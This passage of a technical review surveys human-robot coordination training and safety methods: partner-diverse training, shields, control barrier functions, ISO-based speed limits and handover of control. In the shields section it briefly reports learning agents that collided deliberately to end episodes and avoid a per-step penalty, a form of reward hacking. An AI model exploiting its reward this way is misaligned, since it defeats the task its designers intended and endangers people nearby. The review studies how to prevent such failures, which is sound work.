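The combination worked a year later. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, begin by training six agents separately, each in self-play across many layouts. They freeze an early, a middle and a late version of each, which gives 18 partners. A new agent then trains with these partners across the same range of layouts:

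maximise E_{m∼M, σ∼P}[J(π, σ; m)] − λL.

The last term is new. L is the agent's error in predicting the next state of the game, and λ sets how much this error counts. One part of the network compresses everything the agent has seen in the episode into a vector z. A second part uses z and the agent's own action to predict the next state, and a third uses z to choose actions. The next state depends on what the partner does, so the agent can predict it well only if z contains information about the partner.

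#### Conventions across varied layouts

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a foraging task in which two agents on a grid earn a reward only if both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Every method did well with familiar partners and goal positions. Ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved to new positions. Cross-environment self-play worked with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it earned about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play.

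Varied environments therefore did not stop conventions from forming. In Jha and colleagues' grid game, by contrast, cross-environment agents from separate runs coordinated almost perfectly. One possible reason, which neither team tested, is that the foraging agents have to agree on one goal even when each is closer to a different one. They need a rule for choosing between those goals, and a rule such as "the first player's nearest goal" works in any layout.

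Conventions also appeared in Overcooked. In Coordination Ring, some partners trained across layouts preferred to carry an onion clockwise from the bottom-left corner, and others preferred to carry it anticlockwise.

#### Overcooked and the trial with people

On the five standard layouts, Cross-Environment Co-Play agents had significantly higher average cross-play returns than every other method in the comparison. The single-layout methods had an advantage on these layouts because the researchers trained a separate agent for each one, while neither cross-environment method was trained on any of them. On 100 generated layouts, the single-layout methods failed and Cross-Environment Co-Play beat cross-environment self-play. It also had the highest return with human proxies. Removing the next-state prediction clearly lowered cross-play returns.

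The human trial had 73 participants, aged 19 to 72. Each was randomly assigned to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring and played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. Besides the new agent, these were Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, cross-environment self-play and PACE, which earns a bonus for identifying its partner. The new agent had a significantly higher average return than each of the others. People also rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating, and were least likely to say it got in their way.

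The comparison did not include Liang and colleagues' generative method or E3T, which had outscored cross-environment self-play when paired with people in the 2025 trial. The result therefore supports a claim only about the six agents tested. The study also did not count collisions, so "got in my way" is the only sign of physical interference.

It is also unclear how much the variety of partners contributed. Zhang and colleagues measured it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

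H(π̄) − (1/N) Σ H(πⱼ),

where H is entropy, πⱼ is the action distribution of partner j in a given state, and π̄ is the average distribution. The value is zero if all partners behave identically. Averaged over the standard layouts, the new method's population scored 0.30, slightly below Fictitious Co-Play at 0.31 and well below CoMeDi at 0.43. The most varied population by this measure did not produce the best teammate for people.

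### Adapting to the partner during play

One fixed way of playing can't suit both a beginner and an expert, so the agent has to work out whom it is playing with. The agents in Jha et al. (2025) do this implicitly, using a network with memory. Without the memory, they could not earn a positive score even in the small grid game.

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of such an inference by training a simple classifier to predict from the vector z whether the agent's partner was an early, middle or late version. The classifier did better than chance throughout the episode and improved as play went on. When applied to games with people, it gave its highest skill rating to the group that reported the most Overcooked experience, though the relationship was weak.

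The agent also acts differently with different partners. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot holds two onions and the nearer pot holds one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to put its onion in the nearer pot, leaving the partner to add the last one. With a barely trained partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot and complete that soup itself. In Cramped Room, one agent moved away from barely trained partners more often. A robot arm that gave beginners more space would be safer.

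But the inference is least reliable at the start, when the agent has seen little of its partner. The analysis of adaptation left out the first ten steps of each episode to give the agent time to form an estimate. The agent also predicted people's movements better when their team scored higher. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that skilled players are easier to predict. If they are right, the agent's predictions are worst for beginners.

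Acting on an early estimate can be dangerous even if the agent reasons perfectly. Take the joint packing plan, worth 8 − 50p when p is the chance that the person fails and gets hurt, and working alone, worth 3. Suppose four packers in five are practised, with p = 0.02, and one in five is new, with p = 0.3. Before the arm has seen anything, the average p is

(0.8 × 0.02) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.076,

so the joint plan is worth 4.2 and the arm joins in. With a new packer, however, the plan is worth −7. If she gets hurt on the first order, the arm's estimate that she is new jumps from 20% to 79%, and it switches to working alone. If she doesn't, the arm becomes more confident that she is practised and carries on. Over five orders, a new packer has an 83% chance of being hurt. The arm learns who she is from the accident that it should have prevented.

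The arm can avoid this by working alone at first and watching whether she reaches across the space it would have used. If slips are as common when the arm keeps clear as when it doesn't, ten orders without a slip bring the chance that she is new below 1%. Working alone lowers the score on the first order by an average of 1.2 points, so an agent trained to maximise average return won't learn to do it if the loss exceeds what the information adds to the return.

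Liang and colleagues gave their agent an explicit estimate of its partner's type, the style vector z. The agent learned faster, but its performance later declined, which they attribute to the agent overfitting the network that infers z.

### Does diversity make the team safer?

There is a reasonable case that an agent trained with clumsy partners is less likely to freeze or behave erratically when a person makes a mistake. Strouse and colleagues found a large improvement when they tested their agent with very poor teammates that acted at random. But the agent had trained with partners of that kind. Its return could still be very low with a person who behaves in some other unexpected way, and an average return can hide this.

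Suppose 80% of packers are experienced, 15% are new, and 5% deliberately block the arm to see what it does. The returns below are invented and count injuries as losses.

| Policy | Practised | New | Blocks the arm | Average | Worst tenth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | −20 | 7.6 | −8 | −20 |
| Watchful | 8 | 6 | 0 | 7.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Solo | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Three training objectives would choose three different policies:

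- The average, E_σ[J(π, σ)], favours the fast policy.
- The worst case, min_σ J(π, σ), favours the solo policy, under which the arm hardly cooperates at all.
- A tail-weighted objective, the average return over the worst tenth of partners, favours the watchful policy.

More varied training might raise the fast policy's returns to 11 with practised packers and 6 with new ones. Its average would rise from 7.6 to 8.7, but the danger to people who block the arm would stay the same.

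Worst-case training concentrates on partners who cannot be helped, if the population includes any. A Fictitious Co-Play population includes untrained partners, and one built by cross-play minimisation may include saboteurs. No agent can do well with some of these partners. One remedy is to compare the agent's return with each partner against the best return any policy could achieve with that partner, and to minimise the largest shortfall. If the three policies in the table are the only options, the largest shortfall is 22 for the fast policy, 2 for the watchful one and 8 for the solo one. Tail-weighted training is less extreme, but it needs many partners, since the worst tenth of a population of 18, as in Cross-Environment Co-Play, is fewer than two partners.

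None of these objectives helps if the reward leaves out injuries. Suppose the fast arm shoves past people who block it and earns 5 for the orders it packs. Without a penalty for injuries, its average return is 8.85 and its worst-tenth and worst returns are both 4, so it ranks first on all three measures.

None of the following methods trains the agent against a separate safety cost. Strouse and colleagues reward deliveries and tomatoes placed in a pot, and they warn that nothing in their method guarantees the partner's welfare. They treat time spent moving as a sign of fewer collisions but do not count collisions. Liang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues asked people about frustration, and Jha and colleagues counted collisions after training. Kang and colleagues add a penalty for certain states, but they note that it is meant to make partners different, not to enforce safety. The main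 human results are evidence that varied training makes better teammates on average. The evidence that it makes safer ones comes mostly from one collision count in a game.

The computation figures in this table come from different hardware and different versions of Overcooked, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Data needed | Computation | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | A list of the game's symmetries | One training run | Does not remove conventions that have no symmetry behind them |
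| Fictitious Co-Play | None from people | 32 partners and one agent, a billion steps each | Scores zero in new kitchens |
| Cross-play minimisation | None from people | Every partner trained from scratch, with several types of game | Partners may sabotage, and CoMeDi missed tomato soup |
| Generative partners | 100,000 simulated games, human recordings, or both | About a day per agent, plus the cost of any population | Repeats gaps in its data |
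| State blocking | None from people | 30 million steps | Trains less with badly impaired partners |
| Cross-environment self-play | A generator of solvable layouts | Three billion steps | Still forms conventions, as in foraging |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | A generator of solvable layouts | About 21 billion steps for six partners and one agent | Predicts movements less well in low-scoring games with people |

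## Keeping actions safe near people during learning and use

Training with varied partners can make dangerous actions rarer, but it doesn't rule out any particular one. Neither does a limit on expected cost, because it applies to an average. A single bad reach at the packing bench can injure someone, so a designer can add a safety filter, which checks each action just before the arm carries it out and changes any that would break a safety limit.

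### Trial and error beside a person

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm in simulation, by trial and error, to pick small objects such as screws from a person's open palm. Contact with the hand is hard to avoid in this task, so they defined safety by contact force, with a limit of 50 N. An arm trained only to reach the object exceeded that limit in 52% of runs. Adding a reward for gentle contact lowered the figure to 13%. Their final reward, which also encouraged smooth movement and smaller steps near the hand, lowered it to 0.2%.

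These figures are for trained policies. During training, the arm must have hit the simulated hand too hard many times before it learned to use less force, and it had to learn from scratch for each version of the reward.

Even if training on this scale were harmless, it would take too long to do with people. Jha and colleagues trained each agent for three billion steps, which would take nine and a half years at ten steps a second. A person also can't be reset after a failure the way a simulator can. Someone who remembers a collision with the arm may flinch or keep her hands back, and the arm would then be learning from behavior that its own mistakes had changed.

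Simulation works best as a substitute where the danger depends mainly on physics. After training, Mulkana and colleagues tested their robot arm in 360 real handovers with 12 people, using a filter to limit its speed, and the measured forces stayed below 10 N. But the simulated hand was a flat 0.5 kg plate, so the training did not include a hand that could flinch or close its fingers.

Recordings can supply some of the missing movement. In *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025) trained a network to forecast hand positions from more than 33,000 one-second recordings. Its forecasts one second ahead were off by 7.3 cm on average, compared with 18.9 cm for a simple linear forecast. The network also gives a range for each forecast. The 90% ranges contained the hand 90.7% of the time, but the 99% ranges contained it only 97.6% of the time.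 Movements outside the 99% ranges were therefore more than twice as common as the network predicted, and these surprising movements are the most likely to cause a collision. Recordings also cannot show how the person would have reacted if the arm had moved differently.

### Shields

A shield enforces a logical rule, such as "the gripper must not enter a bin that contains a hand". Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function that takes the current state and returns a set of permitted actions, which must never be empty. Their shield acts before the agent chooses:

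1. It identifies the actions that would break the rule in the current state.
2. It sets the probability of each of those actions to zero.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, and the agent chooses among the actions that are left.

Suppose the arm's policy gives a probability of 0.6 to reaching left, 0.3 to reaching right and 0.1 to waiting. If a hand is in the left bin, the shield removes "left", and the other two probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.25. A shield can also act after the agent chooses, blocking an unsafe action and penalizing the agent. During training, a person can do the blocking instead.

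Designers usually derive a shield from a model of the environment, and the model has to predict more than one step ahead. If the gripper needs 10 cm to stop, an action that brings it within 5 cm of a hand at full speed breaks no rule yet but leaves no safe action afterwards, so the shield has to block it too.

Melcer and colleagues had no such model, so they trained a network to learn the shield from collisions. In two Overcooked kitchens, the number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero, and the agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded ones, which were still colliding late in training. Agents given a large penalty for collisions instead of a shield did not learn to cook, because the penalty discouraged movement too strongly. In a separate navigation task, the agents at first learned to collide immediately, since this ended the episode and avoided a small penalty for every further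 step, but the learned shield soon prevented this.

A shield that learns from collisions has to be trained in simulation, because collisions must occur during training. The method also assumes that every agent sees the whole state and that a safe action always exists, but a moving arm may not always have one.

Safety is harder to guarantee when a teammate is human. In a team of machines, a designer can give each agent its own list of permitted actions so that every combination is safe. For example, one agent may reach left or wait, and the other may reach right or wait. A designer cannot restrict a person's actions this way. If a robot arm has to allow for anything its human teammate might do, its only safe action is to wait. To do more, it needs an estimate of where her hand is going and how fast.

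### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a filter adjust continuous quantities such as speed, rather than permit or forbid whole actions. It is a function h of the state that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. In *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a rate constant. This means that the safety margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy proposed.

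Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from a person, the minimum gap is 0.5 m and α is 1 per second. With d as the distance between them, the margin is

h = d − 0.5 = 1.0 m.

If the robot approaches at speed v_R and the person at speed v_H, the gap shrinks at v_R + v_H. The condition becomes

v_R ≤ α(d − 0.5) − v_H = 1.0 m/s − v_H.

If the person stands still and the policy outputs 0.7 m/s, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the policy outputs 1.2 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1.0 m/s. The limit falls as the robot gets closer to the person. If the robot always moves at this limit, the margin shrinks in proportion to exp(−αt), so it is 0.37 m after one second and 0.14 m after two, and it never reaches zero.

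In two or three dimensions, the filter changes the movement as little as possible by adjusting only the part directed at the person. If the policy outputs 1.2 m/s towards her and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 1.0 m/s and leaves the sideways movement unchanged.

A larger α lets the robot approach faster and brake later. Raising α from 1 to 2 raises the limit at 1.5 m from 1.0 to 2.0 m/s, minus the person's approach speed in both cases. But a robot moving at the limit towards someone standing still has to brake at α²h, which at 1.5 m is 4 m/s² when α = 2 and 1 m/s² when α = 1. If its brakes are too weak, it will cross the boundary even though the formula implies it can't.

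### Worst case or forecast

The filter needs a value for v_H, the person's approach speed. A forecast of 0.2 m/s allows the robot to approach at 0.8 m/s. A cautious designer might instead assume a brisk walk of 1.6 m/s, which lowers the limit to −0.6 m/s. The robot then has to back away at 0.6 m/s even if the person is standing still.

| Distance | Limit with a forecast of 0.2 m/s | Limit with a worst case of 1.6 m/s |
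|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 1.8 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.8 m/s | Back away at 0.6 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.1 m/s | Back away at 1.3 m/s |

Under the worst-case assumption, the robot arm may approach only when the person is more than 2.1 m away. People who share a packing bench with it stand closer than that, so the arm would do no useful work.

The forecast that lets the arm work can be wrong. Suppose the arm is 1.5 m from the person and approaching at 0.8 m/s when she lunges towards it at 1.6 m/s. The controller takes 0.1 seconds to register the change, and the gap shrinks to 1.26 m in that time. The filter then commands a retreat, but if the arm can change its velocity by at most 2.5 m/s each second, it needs 0.96 seconds to go from approaching at 0.8 m/s to retreating at 1.6 m/s, as fast as she is coming. By then the gap has shrunk by another 1.15 m to 11 cm, well below the minimum of 0.5 m.

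Busellato and colleagues take a middle course by widening the gap when the forecast is uncertain. Their filter requires a distance of

d_min + γσ,

where σ measures the uncertainty of the forecast along the line between the robot and the hand, and γ sets how much it counts. It applies this requirement to the forecast positions over the next second. For the hand's current position it requires only d_min. If uncertainty adds 0.3 m to the minimum gap in the example above, the speed limit falls from 0.8 to 0.5 m/s.

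The first test of the filter used a wooden hand that a second robot repeatedly raised into the arm's path. In the second test, a person copied the same movement while the arm delivered an object to her other hand. A violation means the arm came more than 10 mm closer than the required distance.

| Filter | Violations per run, wooden hand | Violations per run, person | Task time with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
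| Current position only | 43.0 | 94.3 | 5.84 s |
| Forecast | 13.3 | 34.3 | 5.65 s |
| Forecast with uncertainty | 0.2 | 2.0 | 5.34 s |

The extra caution did not slow the task down, because the arm took a shorter path. The uncertainty term seems to account for much of the improvement, because the same filter averaged 7.0 violations with the wooden hand when γ was set to zero.

The evidence is thin, however. The researchers tested each filter in five runs with the wooden hand and three with a person, and the only person tested made a prescribed movement. They also chose the best value of γ using the same wooden-hand test that they used to compare the filters. The person's movements still caused ten times as many violations as the wooden hand's.

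Two features of the design also weaken the guarantee. The added distance can never exceed d_min, so in the example the robot may still approach at 0.3 m/s even when the forecast is almost worthless. The filter may also break either requirement in exchange for a penalty, which ensures that it always finds an answer but turns a hard limit into a heavily weighted preference.

### The industrial rule

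Factories had rules for robots near people long before anyone proposed training the robots with reinforcement learning. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers two common ways for people and robots to share a workspace. Power and force limiting allows only gentle contact, while speed and separation monitoring prevents contact by slowing the robot as a person approaches.

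Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, describe the usual way to calculate the speed limit for separation monitoring. It assumes that the person walks towards the robot at a constant speed, which they set to 1.6 m/s, and asks whether the robot could stop before the gap became too small. If T is the robot's reaction time, a its braking rate and C the minimum gap, the highest permitted speed v satisfies

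vT + v²/(2a) + v_H(T + v/a) = d − C.

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before and during braking, and the third is the distance the person covers in the meantime.

With their values of 0.15 seconds for T and 2.5 m/s² for a, and the example's distances of 1.5 m and 0.5 m, the answer is 0.8 m/s. The robot needs 0.47 seconds to stop and travels 0.25 m in that time, while the person walks 0.75 m. Under the same assumption about the person, the barrier function required the robot to back away. The industrial rule is more permissive because it maintains the gap only until the robot has stopped, so a person who keeps walking will bump into the stationary arm.

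Even so, the rule stops a great deal of work at close range. Parma and colleagues used a minimum gap of 0.25 m, and with their settings the robot may not approach at all once the person is within 0.49 m. The rule also treats her as walking towards the robot even if she is standing still or leaving. They therefore replaced the fixed assumption with measurements:

1. A camera tracks 18 points on the person's body, from which the controller estimates their speed and acceleration.
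2. For each pair of points on the person and the robot, the controller calculates the smallest gap that would occur if the robot braked now and the person kept accelerating at her present rate.
3. The barrier function h is this predicted gap minus the minimum gap.
4. Every 2 milliseconds, the controller chooses joint accelerations that follow the planned path as closely as the barrier condition permits. It can slow the robot down, or let it swerve within a fixed distance of the path.
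5. If no acceleration meets all the conditions, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

In a simulated run of 15,000 seconds (just over four hours), the robot completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task under the usual rule and 789 under the new controller. A third version, with no limit on how far the robot could swerve, completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points on its route, compared with 93% for the new controller. In this version, the robot also swung into the space where the person worked.

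The comparison is better evidence about productivity than about safety. All three controllers faced the same recorded human movements, so the person could not react to the robot, and the paper does not report how often each controller broke the minimum gap. In a test with live tracking, the new controller sometimes moved the robot towards the person when the two were already too close. Parma and colleagues explain that the person had sped up faster than the robot could reverse, and they suggest a larger minimum gap. This remedy is sensible, but it sacrifices some productivity. The robot's movements towards the person are also hard to reconcile with their claim that the method "mathematically guarantees safety".

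Their robot followed a programmed route, but the same controller could check movements proposed by a learned policy, because its calculation doesn't depend on where the planned movement comes from. This is the main reason filters appeal to anyone who has to certify a machine that learns.

### Constraints that conflict

Suppose the arm is between two people. The packer is 0.9 m to its right and moving towards it at 0.6 m/s, and a colleague is standing 0.6 m to its left. With a minimum gap of 0.5 m and α = 1, the packer's constraint limits the arm's speed to the right to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 m/s, so the arm must move left at 0.2 m/s or more. The colleague's constraint lets it move left at 0.1 m/s at most, so no speed satisfies both constraints, although the arm could satisfy either one alone.

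Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) give an example with three simulated air taxis in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*. Any two of the aircraft start far enough apart to avoid each other, but when all three try to avoid one another at once, they come closer than the safety distance. Control theorists call such a starting point a "leaky corner". Finding all of these points in advance would require a safety analysis of every combination of agents, which soon becomes computationally impossible as the number of agents grows.

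Their method tries to keep agents out of those situations in three layers:

- The learned policy avoids crowds. Training penalises an agent when two or more others are within a set range of it and getting closer, but not when only one is.
- A selection step finds the neighbour with the smallest safety margin.
- A control barrier function corrects the agent's action with respect to that neighbour.

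The safety analysis determines the range used in the top layer, which is 1.0 m for small drones that must stay 0.5 m apart. Beyond that range, an agent could escape a neighbour even if the neighbour moved in the worst possible way, so the agent should be able to deal with one close neighbour while the others keep away. Choi and colleagues report fewer conflicts in tests with real drones and simulated air taxis, with little loss of efficiency. They also note that the guarantee covers one agent and its neighbours but not conflicts among those neighbours as they move out of the way.

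The training schedule would be unsuitable for learning beside people. The first half of training has no filter or penalty, and the safety distance then grows gradually from zero. This lets the agents explore, much as the delayed penalties did in TanksWorld, but it requires a simulator where nobody can get hurt.

The filter itself is also difficult to apply to a team that includes a person. In its cooperative form, both agents solve the same problem and each carries out its own half of the solution. If the robot and the person are again 1.5 m apart, and without the filter the robot would approach at 0.8 m/s and the person at 1.6 m/s, the filter takes 0.7 m/s off each speed to bring their sum down to the limit of 1.0 m/s. The robot continues towards her at 0.1 m/s on the assumption that she will slow to 0.9 m/s. She does not know that she is supposed to slow down, so the gap closes at 1.7 m/s.

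Choi and colleagues also provide a filter that assumes the other agent will act in the most dangerous way it can. This filter is the safer of the two around a person, but like the worst-case speed limit, it may leave the robot unable to work near them.

### Policies that depend on the filter

A filter can prevent collisions during training, but it also changes what the policy learns. If the filter limits speed to 0.8 m/s, it reduces proposals of 0.9 m/s and 3.0 m/s to 0.8 m/s, and both lead to the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the policy to propose lower speeds.

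Yang, Werner and colleagues measured this in a simple simulation where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The table shows how often the agent succeeded in 1,000 test layouts.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

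When the filter was removed, the policy trained with it did worse than a policy trained without one. Penalising the policy each time the filter corrects it fixes this, because the policy learns to propose safe actions itself. The penalty is proportional to how far the proposed action was from a safe one.

The researchers used this approach to train a humanoid robot that avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. They argue that noisy measurements make filters unreliable on real robots. Running without a filter may be acceptable on a staircase. Near a person, the penalty gives good reason to expect the filter to make fewer corrections, but it doesn't justify removing the filter, since the best policy still failed in 7.3% of layouts without it.

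Li, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026), in *SAGE*, studied the problem in teams that carry a load together. Their results cover nine simulated tasks in which three carriers steer a shared load through gates, corridors and a maze. A single filter adjusts all the robots' actions together, because each robot's movement shifts the load and affects the others. The baseline is again HAPPO, which has no safety limit of its own.

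| Method | Tasks completed | Collision steps per 1,000 | Loads dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| HAPPO with the filter | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| SAGE | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

Adding the filter to HAPPO almost eliminated collisions, but the carriers dropped the load more than twice as often. SAGE reversed most of this increase, but its carriers still dropped more loads than those without a filter. The filter enforces only the limits written into it. A person helping to carry a table can get hurt if a robot bumps into her, but also if the robot avoids her and the table lands on her foot.

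SAGE has two parts, and both operate only during training. The first replaces the filter's hard cut with a soft one when the learning algorithm calculates how to update the policy. For a single constraint, the soft cut divides the excess over the limit by 1 + κ, where κ is an adjustable penalty. With a limit of 0.8 m/s and κ = 4, a proposal of 1.8 m/s becomes 1.0 m/s and a proposal of 1.3 m/s becomes 0.9 m/s. The results still differ, though by less, so the policy can learn that lower proposals are better. The hard filter still checks every action before the robot carries it out.

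If each robot improves its policy separately, the combined changes may not improve the team as a whole, especially when the robots share a filter. The other part of SAGE therefore calculates an update for the whole team as well, and corrects the robots' individual updates when they drift too far from it. The soft cut alone raised the success rate to 67.7%, and the two parts together raised it to 71.0%.

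The trained policies still relied on the filter. Li and colleagues report that the soft cut reduced the size of the filter's corrections by 85% during training. Under deployment conditions, the corrections shrank by 38%, from 0.21 to 0.13. The share of proposals that broke a limit fell from 29% to 21%, so about one proposal in five would still be unsafe if the filter failed.

They also tested the system with two Unitree G1 humanoid robots, which carried a board with a human partner. The person held a long edge on the way out and a short end on the way back, and the team made four trips in each arrangement. The team kept the board steady, with a standard deviation in height of 1.0 to 1.3 cm, and stayed at least 9.1 cm from obstacles. In other trials, the team carried loads such as an octagonal table through narrow passages.

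The filter treats the person's measured movement as fixed and adjusts only the robots, so it does not mistakenly rely on her to carry out half of the solution. But it assumes that she will keep moving as she was when the sensors last measured her. If she stumbles, the robots can respond only after the next measurement. Li and colleagues claim only that the system is feasible on this hardware. They did not run the same trips without the filter, and they measured the board and the obstacles but not the forces on the person.

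### When the inputs are wrong

A control barrier function is guaranteed to keep the margin at or above zero if the measurements are correct, the person moves no faster than the assumed maximum speed, the robot carries out the filter's commands, and at least one action meets every constraint. Li and colleagues state most of these conditions and attribute the remaining collisions in their simulations to errors in the filter's prediction of the next step.

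Measurement errors reduce the safety margin. If the minimum gap is 50 cm and the camera places a person 20 cm further away than she is, the robot can come as close as 30 cm to her. A designer can add the largest likely error to the minimum gap, provided that someone has measured that error in the lighting and clutter of the actual workplace.

It is worse if the sensors miss her completely, because the filter then has no gap to protect and lets the arm move at full speed. The same happens if a carton hides her hand. The filter should treat any space the sensors can't see as if a person were at its nearest edge. If a carton hides everything more than 0.9 m from the gripper, and the designer assumes a hidden person might approach at 0.2 m/s, the limit is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2 m/s. The sensors also have to cover the right parts of the body. In the tests by Busellato and colleagues, the filter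 tracked only the person's right hand, while the arm was delivering an object to her left.

Braking is the usual response when no action satisfies all the constraints, and Parma and colleagues chose it too. It is often right for a robot arm above a bench, but it can be wrong for a robot holding up one end of a table, and it is impossible for an air taxi that has to keep moving to stay in the air. Each machine therefore needs its own fallback, worked out in advance.

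One kind of limit still applies when the robot has lost track of the person. Mulkana and colleagues capped the kinetic energy of their arm's gripper at 0.30 joules:

½mv² ≤ 0.30.

The energy cap limits the 0.93 kg gripper to 0.80 m/s. The filter needs only the robot's own speed, so it still works when a hand is hidden or a forecast is wrong. The paper describes the cap as a guarantee that contact force stays below 50 N, but force also depends on how quickly the gripper stops. At top speed, the gripper has a momentum of 0.75 newton-seconds. If a soft palm stops it in 15 milliseconds, the average force is 50 N. If it traps a finger against the edge of a steel bin and stops in 5 milliseconds, the average force is 150 N.

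## Deciding who acts and how a person takes over

A safety filter can slow or redirect the arm, but it can't determine whether the arm or the person should do the job. The designer has to decide that separately, along with how control passes between them during the task.

### Four ways to share control

The simplest arrangement is fixed roles. At the packing bench, the arm could take every part from the left bin and the person every part from the right. This avoids the need to coordinate turns, but nobody covers the left bin if the arm jams.

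Blending combines both members' commands into one movement:

u = w·u_H + (1 − w)·u_R,

where u_H is the person's command, u_R is the robot's, and w is the weight on the person's. In the common version that Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, describe, the robot treats her input as a noisy clue to her goal and uses its prediction of that goal to decide how much to help. This suits someone who is steering continuously anyway, such as a person guiding a robot arm with a joystick. Banik and Hovakimyan object that she must supply input at every step, and that the method depends on accurate predictions and hand-tuned weights. Blending can also turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. If she steers left around a post and the robot steers right, equal weights send the load straight into it.

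If w can only be 0 or 1, it acts as a switch that gives one member full control at a time. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes a switch like this for each machine in a team, so a person could fly one drone while software flies the rest. A manager can set the switch during the task, or the person can watch the machine and take over when she sees trouble.

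No arrangement suits every task. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, draw on earlier work that names three considerations for choosing one: how complex the task is, how much time there is to decide, and how certain the information is. They expect machines to take repetitive and data-heavy roles while people check the data and recommendations. They also cite a scheduling study in which teams did best when a person mediated between the human and machine members, so the manager can be a person. The table applies the three considerations to the four arrangements.

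| Arrangement | Suits | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | Work that divides cleanly and rarely changes | One member must cover for the other |
| Blending | Continuous steering by a person who is already engaged | The two may pick opposite ways round an obstacle |
| Delegating manager | Members with different strengths, and time for a handover | Both need to act at once |
| Person who watches and intervenes | Long routine work where trouble is rare and develops slowly | Danger develops faster than she can react |

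### A manager that learns to delegate

Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, trained a manager by reinforcement learning to choose between an automated driving system and a simulated human driver. Their follow-up on risk-averse teams measures how close such a manager comes to the best possible choices. Two agents share a small grid with a start, a goal and some failure cells, and only one of them moves at a time:

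1. The manager gives control to one agent, which moves one cell at a time towards the goal.
2. The manager observes nothing until that agent comes within a set distance of a failure cell. The researchers tried distances from 0 to 3 cells.
3. The manager then sees the current state and chooses who acts next. It may choose the same agent again.
4. The chosen agent continues until it next comes too close, reaches the goal or enters a failure cell. Entering a failure cell ends the episode.
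5. At the end, the manager receives 1 − tanh(νρ) if the team reached the goal and −tanh(νρ) if it did not. Here ρ is the number of interventions, and ν sets how much they count.

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the penalty never exceeds the reward for success. Fuchs and colleagues include the penalty because a manager that switches too often might not be practical. But ρ counts every intervention, even one that leaves the same agent in control, so the manager mostly learns from the penalty to choose agents that stay away from hazards.

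A large penalty can have the opposite effect. Suppose ν is 0.1 and a careful agent always reaches the goal, but its route triggers ten interventions. The manager earns 1 − tanh(1), or 0.24. Another agent triggers none when it succeeds, but half the time it enters a failure cell after two interventions. It earns the manager an average of

(0.5 × 1) − (0.5 × tanh(0.2)) = 0.40,

so the manager learns to prefer the agent that fails half the time.

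In the experiments, training had penalised some agents more than others for going near failure cells. The researchers ran 50 episodes for each pair of agents at each intervention distance and scored each episode as the number of moves plus the number of interventions. A shortest-path calculation gave the best possible score. In a grid of hallways, every team matched it at distances of 0 to 2 and came within half a point at 3. On a diagonal path between failure cells, teams that included an agent trained without the penalty scored about 9.5 at a distance of 1, where the best possible was 8. In a maze, teams of two cautious agents scored 17 where 14 or 15 was possible, because neither agent would take the short route past a failure cell, whichever one the manager chose.

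These results show that the manager can learn to delegate efficiently, but they provide little evidence about accidents. Every agent reached the goal in every test, so the manager never had to prevent a failure, and no people took part. The manager also observes only the moments when an agent has already come too close to a failure cell. If one of the two agents were a person, the manager would not detect that she was getting tired until then.

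### When a switch is worth its cost

A simpler rule passes control whenever the expected harm it avoids exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose the arm is lowering a stack of cartons that has begun to lean, and the job will take ten more seconds. The arm can't just stop, because the stack would fall. With invented figures, the expected harm is 1 unit per second if the arm stays in control and 0.2 if an alert person takes over with a hand controller. Switching costs 3, for the interruption to her own work and the jolt as control changes. The switch avoids

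10 − 2 = 8

units of harm, which is more than 3, so she should take over.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, calculate a rule of this kind instead of learning it, and add the chance p that the person's takeover actually happens. If B is the benefit and h the cost to her of switching, a takeover is worthwhile when pB exceeds h, or

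B > h/p.

For the leaning stack, p must exceed 3/8. In one paper, p is the probability that she uses her authority, while in the other, *Flip-Team*, it is the probability that her attempt succeeds. An alarm would help raise the first probability, and a more responsive controller would help raise the second.

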